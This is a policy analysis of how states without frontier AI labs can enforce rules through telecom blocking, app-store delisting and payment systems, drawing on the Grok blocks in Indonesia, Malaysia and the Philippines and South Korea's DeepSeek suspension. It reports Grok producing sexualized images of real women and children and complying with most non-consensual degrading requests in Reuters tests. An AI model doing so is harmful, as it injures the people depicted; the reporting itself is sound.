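# Which layers of the AI stack give states without frontier labs real enforcement leverage

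## What can a state enforce when the leading AI companies are all abroad?

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in almost every other country use them. A company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability is called a frontier lab. A government with no frontier lab in its territory can pass laws about AI, but it can act only on what is inside its borders, and the engineers, the training runs and the people who decide how a model behaves are elsewhere. An AI service depends on layers, together called the AI stack, that run from chips and data centers through models and cloud services to apps, networks and payments. Some of those layers are local almost everywhere. A state has enforcement leverage when it can use them to make a company do something it would not otherwise do, by imposing a penalty or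 credibly threatening one.

States in this position are often called middle powers, a term that international relations scholars have never agreed how to define. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines it for AI. A middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy the model. The definition does not depend on wealth, so it includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers. An earlier usage covered only the most advanced economies outside the two leaders and would have excluded both.

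Schwab and colleagues count a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, going by outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. They take this threshold from a 2025 Californian law, Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold. The French state can therefore summon a model developer, but not the developers of the most powerful models its citizens use. One large training run could move France out of the category of states without frontier developers, though Mistral would still depend on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out.

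Most advice to middle powers is about AI supply. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that they specialize in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries or spread their bets among suppliers. Brookings recommends that they pool their strengths. Enforcement is a narrower problem that governments face now, regardless of what they manage to build later.

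### One question from Jakarta

Indonesia is not among the twenty jurisdictions in that mapping, but it fits the definition well. In October 2025, it ranked among the top fifteen countries by the share of internet users who had used ChatGPT in the past month (Santika, 2026, *Indonesia Among Top 15 Countries with Highest ChatGPT Users in 2025*). Suppose one such user in Jakarta pays for ChatGPT Go, the cheaper subscription to OpenAI's chatbot, and types a question into a phone, and the model runs in a data center abroad.

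The app came from Google's or Apple's store. Both companies are American, but because they serve Indonesians, they fall under Indonesia's Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020. It requires every private "electronic system provider", domestic or foreign, to register with the government before operating. The ministry of communication and digital affairs can order an unregistered service to comply and have access to it blocked if it does not.

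The question then leaves the phone over a mobile network, such as Telkomsel's. The state has the most control at this step because it licenses the operator, can fine it, and can give it orders about its everyday business. In July 2026, for example, the Constitutional Court required mobile operators to offer plans that let customers keep unused data, as Roshali (2026) reported in *Komdigi Hormati Putusan MK, Siap Kaji Regulasi Kuota Internet Tak Hangus*. Telkomsel cannot read the question because the app encrypts it, but it can normally see which service the phone is contacting and can refuse to carry the traffic.

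A question to ChatGPT reaches OpenAI's own systems through a content network, whose machines stand between websites and their visitors, absorb attacks and forward legitimate requests. Cloudflare, of San Francisco, has provided that network for ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and the social network X became unreachable when Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025. That same week the Indonesian ministry was threatening to block Cloudflare. The Jakarta Post's *Cloudflare services may be blocked govt warns* (2025) reports that the company had not registered and that, according to the ministry, more than 76 percent of some 10,000 gambling sites it had blocked used Cloudflare to hide their addresses. The ministry does not license Cloudflare. It threatened to have Indonesian operators block the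 company's traffic, which would also affect every lawful site behind Cloudflare.

The question travels from the content network to a cloud data center, where the model produces an answer (a step called inference), and the answer returns by the same route. Indonesia cannot license or inspect a foreign data center, but it can ask OpenAI to register. The ministry said in February 2023 that it would do so if the company targeted Indonesians, according to Tempo's *Indonesian Kominfo Talks of ChatGPT and PSE Regulations* (2023). In November 2025 it formally notified 25 unregistered services, including OpenAI, and VOI published the list in *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia*.

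The ministry does act on such letters. On 25 February 2026 it restricted the login page of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, because the foundation had not registered. The foundation then committed to register, according to VOI's *Komdigi Promises Wikimedia Access Will Return to Normal After PSE Registration* (2026). In September the ministry wrote to another 25 services and gave them until the 22nd, according to Almira's *25 PSE Privat Terancam Diblokir jika Tak Daftar ke Komdigi, Apa Saja?* (2026). Seven had still not registered on the 28th, and the ministry gave them until 1 October, CNN Indonesia reported in *7 PSE Tak Kunjung Daftar, Komdigi Beri Tenggat Waktu Hingga 1 Oktober* (2026). So the threat of a block does get foreign organizations to register, but registering is a far smaller burden for a company than altering a model.

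The US government has far more control over frontier labs than states without them do. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that required Anthropic, a frontier lab, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

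### The subscription fee

Indonesian users can pay for ChatGPT in several ways. The phone company Telkomsel sells ChatGPT Go together with mobile data, at first from Rp 50,000 (about $3) for up to two months and then at Rp 75,000 a month, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Telkomsel, OpenAI launch SEA's first ChatGPT Go bundled plan in Indonesia*. A single licensed Indonesian company then handles both the traffic and the payment. Users who subscribe inside the app may instead pay Apple or Google, which passes on OpenAI's share. Card payments on the website go through an Indonesian bank, an international card network and OpenAI's payment processor. Of those three, the Indonesian state licenses the bank and can fine it and give it orders.

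States can tax foreign AI companies' sales more easily than their profits. Schwab and colleagues describe middle powers as facing companies they "cannot license or tax", which is roughly right for taxes on profits. But in November 2025 Indonesia appointed OpenAI to collect value-added tax (VAT) from its Indonesian customers, according to the Directorate General of Taxes' *Pajak Digital Capai Rp44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE* (2025). The directorate's rules require appointed foreign sellers to charge the tax, pay it over monthly and file quarterly returns. About five months later, in April 2026, the tax office removed OpenAI from the list of collectors, calling this an administrative adjustment and giving no reason, according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services* (2026).

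Since July 2026 Indonesia has been able to collect VAT on foreign digital purchases without the seller's help. A finance ministry regulation of 20 July, which PwC's *VAT collection procedures for cross-border digital transactions* (2026) summarizes, requires appointed banks and other payment firms to send the details of each purchase to a domestic company, PT Jalin Pembayaran Nusantara, by the time they authorize the payment. Jalin confirms within a day whether tax is due. The bank or payment firm then collects 11/111 of the price, or about Rp 7,400 on Rp 75,000, and has seven days from Jalin's confirmation to hand it over. The regulation concerns tax and, in PwC's account, includes no power to stop a payment. But the data include the seller's name and country, so the government is building a record of which foreign companies Indonesians pay, and how much.

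### Where the idea comes from

Lawyers were studying how to enforce laws through intermediaries long before chatbots existed. *Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) divides data's path into five phases: the source, the source's internet provider, the "cloud" of networks in the middle, the recipient's internet provider, and the recipient. Early attempts to suppress illegal material targeted the source, but Pennsylvania targeted the recipient's internet provider. Its attorney general could obtain a court order requiring providers, under threat of criminal liability, to block Pennsylvanians' access to sites with illegal pornography, wherever those sites were. Zittrain found the law technically clumsy and constitutionally vulnerable but expected the approach to work once refined. He advised governments to press whichever party offers the best combined chance of legal responsibility and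 successful enforcement. A blocking order to Telkomsel uses the same method as Pennsylvania's law, since it requires the users' internet provider to cut off access.

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) generalized this, arguing that territorial governments still rule online, largely because users depend on providers, search engines and card companies that have a presence in some country. Kerr's review of the book, *Enforcing Law Online* (2007), summarizes its point about such controls: "Users can work around these limits, but most won't."

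*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the source of much of the current talk of chokepoints, deals with a different kind of power. Farrell and Newman observe that global networks of money and information tend to concentrate in a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). The hubs lie mainly in the advanced industrial economies, above all the United States, because well-connected hubs attract more connections and because American and other Western firms led the relevant wave of innovation. Besides hosting a hub, a state needs domestic institutions that let it order surveillance or exclusion. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that Washington had the institutions to cut others off from financial messaging, if its allies agreed, but not from the internet. The June 2026 directive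 to Anthropic suggests that export-control law now gives Washington the authority to cut others off from AI models.

Indonesia has no hub of that sort. If it blocks a chatbot on Telkomsel's network, users in Brazil are unaffected. A middle power's chokepoints control access only to its own country, so all it can withhold is its own customers. Farrell and Newman call this older form of influence market power and deliberately distinguish it from the kind they study. Market power has a limit that the other kind lacks, because a company can always choose to give up the market.

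### Three depths of effect

Suppose a country objects that a chatbot gives betting tips to teenagers. The shallowest effect would be to deny access in that country, which the government might do by ordering network operators to block the service. This would cut off adults as well as teenagers and leave the model unchanged. A deeper effect would be a local change to the product. The company might keep its users in the country by adding an age check and a filter for accounts there, though teenagers elsewhere would still get tips. The deepest effect would be a change to the model or its development everywhere. The company might retrain the model to refuse to advise minors on betting in any country, or hold back its next model until it has tested for the problem.

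How far a state's demand reaches depends heavily on whether the company can limit its response to the people the demand concerns. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo said it could not do this for France alone and, with its French assets at risk of seizure, took the auctions down altogether. Within a few years, Kerr notes, commercial services could identify a user's country with up to 99 percent accuracy. A company in Yahoo's position today would hide the page only from users in France. Like Yahoo's removal of the auctions, Anthropic's suspension affected people the order did not concern, because nationality, unlike location, is still hard to check online. For most demands that a middle power makes, the company can easily sort users by country, and the effect will stop at the border.

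Researchers disagree about whether this also holds for rules about the model itself, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, with full risk assessments for European customers and minimal disclosure elsewhere. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much, so signatories follow the code worldwide. They may be describing different duties. A company can easily vary its documentation by country, often without having to change the product anywhere, but it can't do the same with a duty it can meet only during training. Few middle powers have tried to impose a duty that must be met during training.

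### Five tests for a layer

Kerr proposed that four things decide whether a law works online: whom it regulates, how expensive and politically difficult enforcement is, how much compliance the law needs, and whether enforcers or evaders are ahead technologically. Combining these with Zittrain's advice and Farrell and Newman's emphasis on hubs gives five tests for any layer of the AI stack.

A state's leverage over a layer depends first on legal reach, meaning whether whoever controls the layer has a license, staff or assets that the state can act against. Telkomsel has all of these in Indonesia, and a data center abroad has none. Leverage also depends on the number of actors. A ministry can write to a few mobile operators or two app stores and check what they did, but it could not do this with thousands of small businesses that each build on a foreign model. The share of use that passes through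 the layer matters separately, because an order can bind everyone it names and still leave most users unaffected. If Telkomsel stopped selling ChatGPT Go, its customers could still pay by card, and anyone could go on using the free version.

The fourth test is how easily people can get around enforcement at that layer. The Indonesian ministry's November 2025 list included Cloudflare's WARP, a free app that encrypts a phone's traffic and can carry it past an operator's filter. How much evasion matters depends on the aim of the rule. A rule meant to keep most children off a chatbot can succeed even if a tenth of them evade it, but that rate is far too high for a rule meant to keep a handful of determined people from getting help with a weapon.

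Finally, enforcement can harm the state itself through lost services, angry voters, damaged businesses and diplomatic trouble. The threat against Cloudflare looks weakest on this count, since the ministry would be cutting Indonesians off from much of the ordinary web to reach gambling sites. A block on ChatGPT alone would be much narrower, though it would still take away a product that Telkomsel's customers have paid for.

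## Can telecom operators shut an AI service out of a country?

Network blocking is an order to internet providers to stop their customers from reaching a named service. To obey, a provider has to pick out the service's traffic from everything it carries. Encryption hides the content, so the provider has to rely on the few details that stay visible. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes these details at length.

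The easiest method is to block the lookup of the service's domain name. Before a phone can open a site such as grok.com, it must get the site's numerical address from a name server, and most phones use one run by their own provider. The provider can set that server to return an error, the address of a warning page or nothing at all. *CERTainty* (2023), a measurement study, found providers tampering with lookups in 26 countries, including Indonesia, the Philippines, Germany and Denmark. Providers in the same country often tampered in different ways, so a single blocking order can have uneven results. The method also fails when a device uses another company's name server, such as Google's or Cloudflare's. However, SoyaCincau (2024), a Malaysian technology site, found that at least one local operator was intercepting those lookups and blocking them too.

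A provider can instead drop all traffic to the service's IP address. Hall and colleagues call this extremely effective, because a user can get past it only by sending traffic through another machine. But many sites can share one address, so blocking it can block the others too. A content network may also serve a single site from hundreds or thousands of addresses, and a router has room to block only a few thousand.

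Operators can block a service more precisely by using its server name. Because one address can host many sites, a device opening a connection normally sends the name of the site unencrypted. Inspection equipment can read that name and cut the connection without blocking other sites at the same address. The equipment is expensive, but Hall and colleagues list China, Egypt, Iran, Qatar, South Korea, Turkey, Turkmenistan and the United Arab Emirates as using the method widely.

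Newer encryption removes this last clue. The internet's main standards body published the method in March 2026 as *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026). The company hosting a site publishes an encryption key, and the visitor's device uses it to send one greeting inside another. The outer greeting carries the host's public name, and the inner one, which only the host can decrypt, names the real site. An operator can tell that a customer is contacting Cloudflare, for example, but not which site behind Cloudflare. Rescorla and colleagues note that the method is not enough by itself, since an unencrypted DNS lookup or a distinctive IP address can still reveal the site.

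When server names are fully hidden, a state can either let the traffic through or block all traffic that uses the new encryption. Hall and colleagues report that China blocked an earlier version of this encryption in 2020, which cut off innocent connections along with forbidden ones. Such a block is practical only while few lawful sites use the technology. Campling, Vixie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* that hiding server names also affects schools, companies and public networks, which read them to filter content.

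Better inspection equipment does not help an operator block a chatbot built into a larger platform. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes three variants of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI: a website, an app, and a version inside Musk's social network X. When someone puts a question to Grok in a post on X, the operator can see only a connection to X, so it would have to block X to block Grok there. The same is true of Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp.

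States can at least count on their operators to carry out an order, because operators need their licenses to do business. The satellite provider Starlink at first refused to block X in Brazil in 2024, but such refusals are rare.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

xAI added an image generator to Grok in the summer of 2025, with a "spicy mode" that allowed adult content. In late December, X users began flooding the chatbot's account with real photographs of women and children and asking it to undress them, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million images in the eleven days to 8 January, of which 23,000 showed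 children, as reported in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, began by sending notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. X's replies of 7 and 9 January dealt mainly with its tools for reporting offensive posts. The regulator thought such tools did not address the risk, which it believed came from Grok's design. Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, reports that X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January.

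On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed on the 11th. The Philippines acted on the 16th, and its telecom regulator had the block in place nationwide within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026).

All three countries left X itself open. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the restriction applied only to Grok (Bernama, *OBSCENE CONTENT*, 2026). The Malaysian news site TRP then tested the block and found that internet providers had cut off Grok's app and website, but Grok still answered inside X, both in the phone app and in a browser (*MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk’s Grok AI (But Not Quite)*, 2026). TRP relayed Grok's explanation that the testers must be using a tool to disguise their connection. A simpler explanation is that the requests traveled as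 ordinary X traffic, which the providers hadn't blocked.

The block therefore missed its main target, X, where users had made their requests to Grok's account and where the images spread. The three governments blocked only xAI's separate product, though doing so made it somewhat less certain that they would leave X alone.

Because Grok is part of X, the governments had a company to deal with. X is a registered provider in Indonesia, and on the day of the block the ministry of communication and digital affairs summoned X to explain Grok's effects and present technical measures against misuse, according to the state news agency ANTARA (2026). X Corp made the written commitment that ended the Indonesian block.

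### What X promised, and to whom

On 14 January X announced technical limits meant to stop users from getting Grok's account to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised further limits in unspecified places where such images are illegal (Kapoor 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The announcement came four days after Indonesia blocked Grok and three days after Malaysia did. The change cannot be attributed to those two blocks alone, because complaints had also come from the European Union, the United Kingdom, India and France (Berry 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Social Media Today attributes it to the combined threat of bans in several regions, on both X and the separate Grok app.

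The Philippines was the first to restore access, on 21 January, after five days. xAI had told the country's cybercrime agency that Grok would "no longer allow any content manipulation" and would exclude pornography altogether. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) describes these as changes for the local market. An official said the government had checked the safeguards and was satisfied. But the finding that the immediate problem had been solved was based on information from xAI, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

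Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after a meeting at which X confirmed that it had the necessary measures in place. The regulator did not say what those measures were (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026), so outsiders had nothing specific to check.

Indonesia kept its block in place for 22 days and obtained the most written commitments. X's letter to the minister promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents. When the ministry began restoring access on 1 February, its director general for digital monitoring, Alexander Sabar, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". ANTARA reports that he also promised continuous checks and a new block if X fell short.

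### Whether the safeguards held

Reuters ran the best test of Grok's safeguards, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented scenarios in which the subjects had not consented, and often told Grok that the person was vulnerable or that the picture was meant to degrade them. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, which shows that such safeguards were possible.

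The Philippines and Malaysia had restored access by the time of Reuters' second round of tests, and Indonesia did so a few days later. The tests do not show whether X kept its promise in these three countries, because the reporters were in the United States and the United Kingdom. If X had limited the feature by location, Grok could have refused requests in the Philippines that it fulfilled in the United Kingdom. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced images in the earlier volume, and that the images now came from private use of the chatbot. The results do rule out the deepest kind of effect, a change to the model everywhere.

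Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In June, Wired found dozens of sexualized images and videos of well-known women, including a US congresswoman, made with Grok. Users were getting past the filters with veiled descriptions. xAI removed the links Wired found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner saw no evidence that the new limits worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). In July, British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). Two US attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce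 nudity* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had not finished it by December.

A company that wants a block lifted has a strong incentive to promise a lot, and less incentive to deliver once access returns, so the state should rely on a promise only as far as it can check it. Checking takes little work in a case like this one. Reuters used nine people and 98 prompts, and a ministry could run the same test from a local connection every month and publish the results. If the company failed, the government could restore the block within a day. A government that accepts unnamed measures, as Malaysia did in public, gives up most of this leverage.

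### Indonesia's two grounds for a block

Indonesia's Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 requires digital services to register before they operate in the country, and its Article 9 requires providers to make sure that their systems neither contain prohibited content nor help to spread it. Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App* reports that the ministry relied on Article 9 against Grok. Sabar had already said that, based on early findings, Grok lacked adequate settings to stop people making pornography from real photographs, according to Literasi Hukum's *Komdigi temporarily suspends access to Grok on X*. The ministry could act under Article 9 even though X had registered.

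Failure to register is a separate ground for blocking, and the ministry first used it on a large scale in late July 2022. It blocked PayPal, the game store Steam, Yahoo and several other services that had missed the deadline. Users were immediately angry, because freelancers kept their earnings in PayPal and players had paid for games they could no longer reach. Within a day or so the ministry reopened PayPal for a few days to let people withdraw their money. Steam and PayPal registered in early August, and access returned.

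The 2022 blocks achieved exactly what the ministry asked for, while the Grok block produced a commitment of uncertain value, probably because the ministry demanded more of xAI. The ministry can confirm a registration by checking its own list, but a safeguard against sexualized images changes a product that xAI had marketed as daring, and somebody has to keep testing it. The PayPal episode also shows that when customers have money or purchases inside a service, the government may have to lift a block before the company gives in. Blocking a chatbot carries less of this risk for now, since most users lose little more than their past conversations and whatever is left of a subscription.

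### How many people go around a block

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, often abroad, so the local operator sees only the tunnel. After almost every large block, VPN companies and the sites that track them report that demand has jumped by hundreds or thousands of percent. These percentages are a poor guide to how many people evade the block, because the starting number is often small and seldom published.

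Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that roughly half of Instagram users in mainland China kept using the app after the authorities blocked it in September 2014. Many used their new VPNs to join Twitter and Facebook as well, which China had blocked years before, so the new block weakened the old ones. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to a circumvention tool, and nearly half never used it. People seem much more likely to get around a block when they lose a service they already rely on than when the service is one they have never had.

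In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the work that programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output from programmers in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of circumvention tools rose. OpenAI did the blocking in this case, but a VPN gets around a company's location check in much the same way as it gets around a telecom operator's filter.

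Users are likely to evade a block on a single chatbot today less often than they evaded the block on Instagram. Switching from Instagram to a rival meant leaving friends and photographs behind, whereas a Grok user can put most questions to ChatGPT or Gemini and lose almost nothing. This makes a block more effective and the threat of one more damaging to the company, since the customers it loses may not come back. But people who want images that rivals refuse to make have the strongest reason to use a VPN, so a block stops casual abusers far more reliably than determined ones.

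### Business users

Companies that build on a model usually have their software send requests to an application programming interface (API), which tends to have a different domain name from the chatbot's website. A government can therefore spare these businesses by ordering operators to block only the chatbot's website. If the order also covers the API's domain, local products that call the model from inside the country stop working whatever their purpose, so a hospital's translation tool would fail along with an image generator.

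Network blocking can work against consumer AI services, but it gives a state little control over business use, because many requests never cross a local operator's network in a form the operator could recognize. If a Jakarta startup rents servers in Singapore, its customers' phones connect to the startup and the Singapore servers contact the model, so an Indonesian operator sees no connection to xAI or OpenAI. Businesses can also reach models through the large cloud companies. Microsoft began offering Grok on its Azure cloud in 2025, and an operator would see that traffic only as a connection to Microsoft. Blocking it would also block part of a cloud that banks and government offices may depend on.

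### AI subscriptions sold with phone plans

Telecom operators have also begun selling AI services. Telkomsel bundles ChatGPT Go with mobile data, and Indian operators have made much larger offers. In July 2025 Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search service. In October Reliance Jio began giving customers on its unlimited 5G plans 18 months of Google's paid Gemini subscription, starting with those aged 18 to 25. Jio and Airtel together serve most of India's mobile users.

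This gives the state additional but limited leverage. An operator that distributes an AI service is a licensed company with local staff, so a regulator can enforce rules against it far more easily than against Perplexity. India could order two operators to check ages before activating a subscription, handle complaints locally, or stop offering a product that breaks its rules. An AI company that relies on an operator for tens of millions of new users would take such an order seriously.

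An operator's leverage weakens once a customer has signed up, because the account is with the AI company and requests go there directly. If Jio stopped its offer, existing subscribers could keep their accounts and everyone else could still use the free version of Gemini. The deals also give operators a reason to argue against blocking a chatbot, since they advertise it to win customers from rivals. In India, the two companies that made these offers would have to carry out most of a block.

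## What does removing an AI product from app stores achieve?

Outside China, almost everyone who installs a phone app gets it from Apple's App Store or Google's Play Store. Both companies divide their stores into national storefronts, and users see the one for the country registered on their account. Delisting means removing an app from one country's storefront. A government can get an app delisted by writing to the two companies, which can remove it within days without affecting other countries.

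Delisting stops new downloads and does little else. People who already have the app keep it but no longer get updates. This matters less for a chatbot than for most software, because the app is mainly an interface to a model that the company can change on its own servers. The website still opens in any browser, and businesses that send requests to the model through an API don't use the store. Some of the most widely used assistants don't need a separate download. Gemini comes installed on many Android phones, and Meta's assistant is part of WhatsApp.

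Android phones can also install an app file from the developer's own site, whereas Apple allows apps from outside its store only in a few places, such as the European Union. In August 2025 Google announced that Android would block apps from developers who had not verified their identity with Google, starting in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It later promised to let experienced users bypass the check. A government could use such a rule to reach apps outside the store by asking Google to withdraw a developer's approval.

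Delisting is much milder than a network block because existing users lose nothing at first. Indonesia's 2022 block of PayPal locked users out of their balances, which delisting the app would not have done. But delisting also does nothing to stop any harm an app is already doing to the people who have it.

### South Korea and DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. Wiseapp Retail estimated that about 1.2 million people there used it on smartphones in the fourth week of that month, which put it second only to ChatGPT (PBS NewsHour, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025).

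On 31 January the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data regulator, wrote to DeepSeek's headquarters asking how it collected and processed personal data. DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm as its local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The commission expected the fixes to take a long time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service until they were done. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from both Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

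So the commission never had to order Apple or Google to do anything. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, later stressed that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily, not because of a ruling. This suited the commission, which told The Korea Daily that a full ban could be controversial before it had established liability (*Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*, 2025). Italy's regulator, by contrast, had ordered DeepSeek to block its chatbot in January after the company failed to address its concerns (The Edge Malaysia, 2025).

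People in South Korea who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone with a web browser could still use DeepSeek online. People with store accounts registered abroad could still download the app. Nam said that the company had no suitable way to deal with installed copies and that blocking was not easy. The commission could only advise people to delete the app or avoid entering personal information. The suspension therefore protected people who had not yet tried DeepSeek but did nothing directly for the million or more who had.

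The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Volcano, had received the text of users' prompts as well as technical data about their devices. Volcano is a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek said that it used Volcano to improve security and the design of the app, and the commission replied that these purposes did not require the prompts. RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the commission's estimate that about 1.5 million people were affected. That figure is the service's 50,000 daily users multiplied by thirty days, so it may count regular users many times.

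DeepSeek's offence lay in how it sent data abroad. Nam pointed out in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had neither told its users nor obtained their permission.

DeepSeek had made many of the corrections before the findings came out. From 17 March it let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, on 28 March it submitted a revised privacy policy, and by 10 April it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano. It also added an age check, which it had lacked even though it told the commission that it did not collect data from children under 14. DeepSeek deleted a line in the old policy that listed users' typing patterns among the data collected, and said it had never collected them.

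The commission then recommended that DeepSeek correct its clear violations by establishing a legal basis for transfers abroad, destroying the prompts already sent to Volcano and publishing its policy in Korean. Where the law was less clear, it recommended improving security, deleting any children's data and appointing a domestic representative. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, the first set of recommendations would count as a corrective order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, and the company would have sixty days to report what it had done.

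The app returned to both storefronts on 28 April. DeepSeek had published a Korean policy with a section specific to the country, named the four foreign recipients and told users that they could refuse the transfers. It had not shown that the old prompts were deleted. A commission official told Asia Business Daily that the commission could confirm this only after receiving the relevant documents (*DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). The commission did not require that confirmation before the app returned. The Sun's *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* reports that the commission considered DeepSeek free to resume downloads after "at least partially reflecting" its recommendations. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

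South Korea got more changes it could verify from DeepSeek than Malaysia got from X over Grok, mainly because it asked for different things. Anyone can read a privacy policy or look for an opt-out button. Only the deletion depended on servers in China that the commission could not inspect, and that demand was still open when the app returned. How much the suspension contributed is unclear, since DeepSeek had promised to cooperate five days before it began. The changes also cost DeepSeek little, and none of them altered how the model answers.

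Throughout the suspension, Korean organizations could still run DeepSeek's models themselves, because the models are open-weight and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* describes this as a meaningful protection for organizations worried about where their data goes, although security flaws in the model itself remain wherever it runs. The suspension would not have covered a Korean bank running DeepSeek on its own servers, and the bank would also have avoided the data transfers that led to the suspension.

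### India's Section 69A

India issues binding orders to app stores under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, 2000. The section lets the central government direct any intermediary, including telecom operators, websites and app stores, to block public access to information. The government must consider a block necessary for India's sovereignty and integrity, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order, or to prevent incitement to serious offences connected with these. Disobedience carries up to seven years in prison and a fine.

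Data protection is not among the listed grounds for blocking an app, but India's government can interpret those grounds broadly. When it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, it said they were sending Indians' data abroad without authorization and treated this as a threat to sovereignty. It could make the same argument about a foreign chatbot.

Under rules issued in 2009, a committee of officials from several ministries examines each request, and the author or the intermediary should get at least 48 hours to respond. In an emergency the government can block first and bring the case to the committee within 48 hours. A separate review committee, also made up of senior officials, must meet at least every two months and can set an order aside. No judge is involved unless somebody sues. Rule 16 requires strict confidentiality about requests, complaints and the action taken on them.

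The government used the section against the messaging app Telegram in June 2026. The National Testing Agency had cancelled May's medical school entrance exam amid allegations of a leak, and was due to repeat it on 21 June. It said Telegram channels were spreading false claims about leaked papers and offering candidates fraudulent access to the questions. The IT ministry restricted Telegram until 22 June. On 16 June the major telecom operators blocked the service, and Apple and Google removed the app, according to Prokerala's *Indian telcos block Telegram; Apple and Google delist app following govt order* (2026). Delisting alone would have been almost useless, since the candidates and the fraudsters already had the app.

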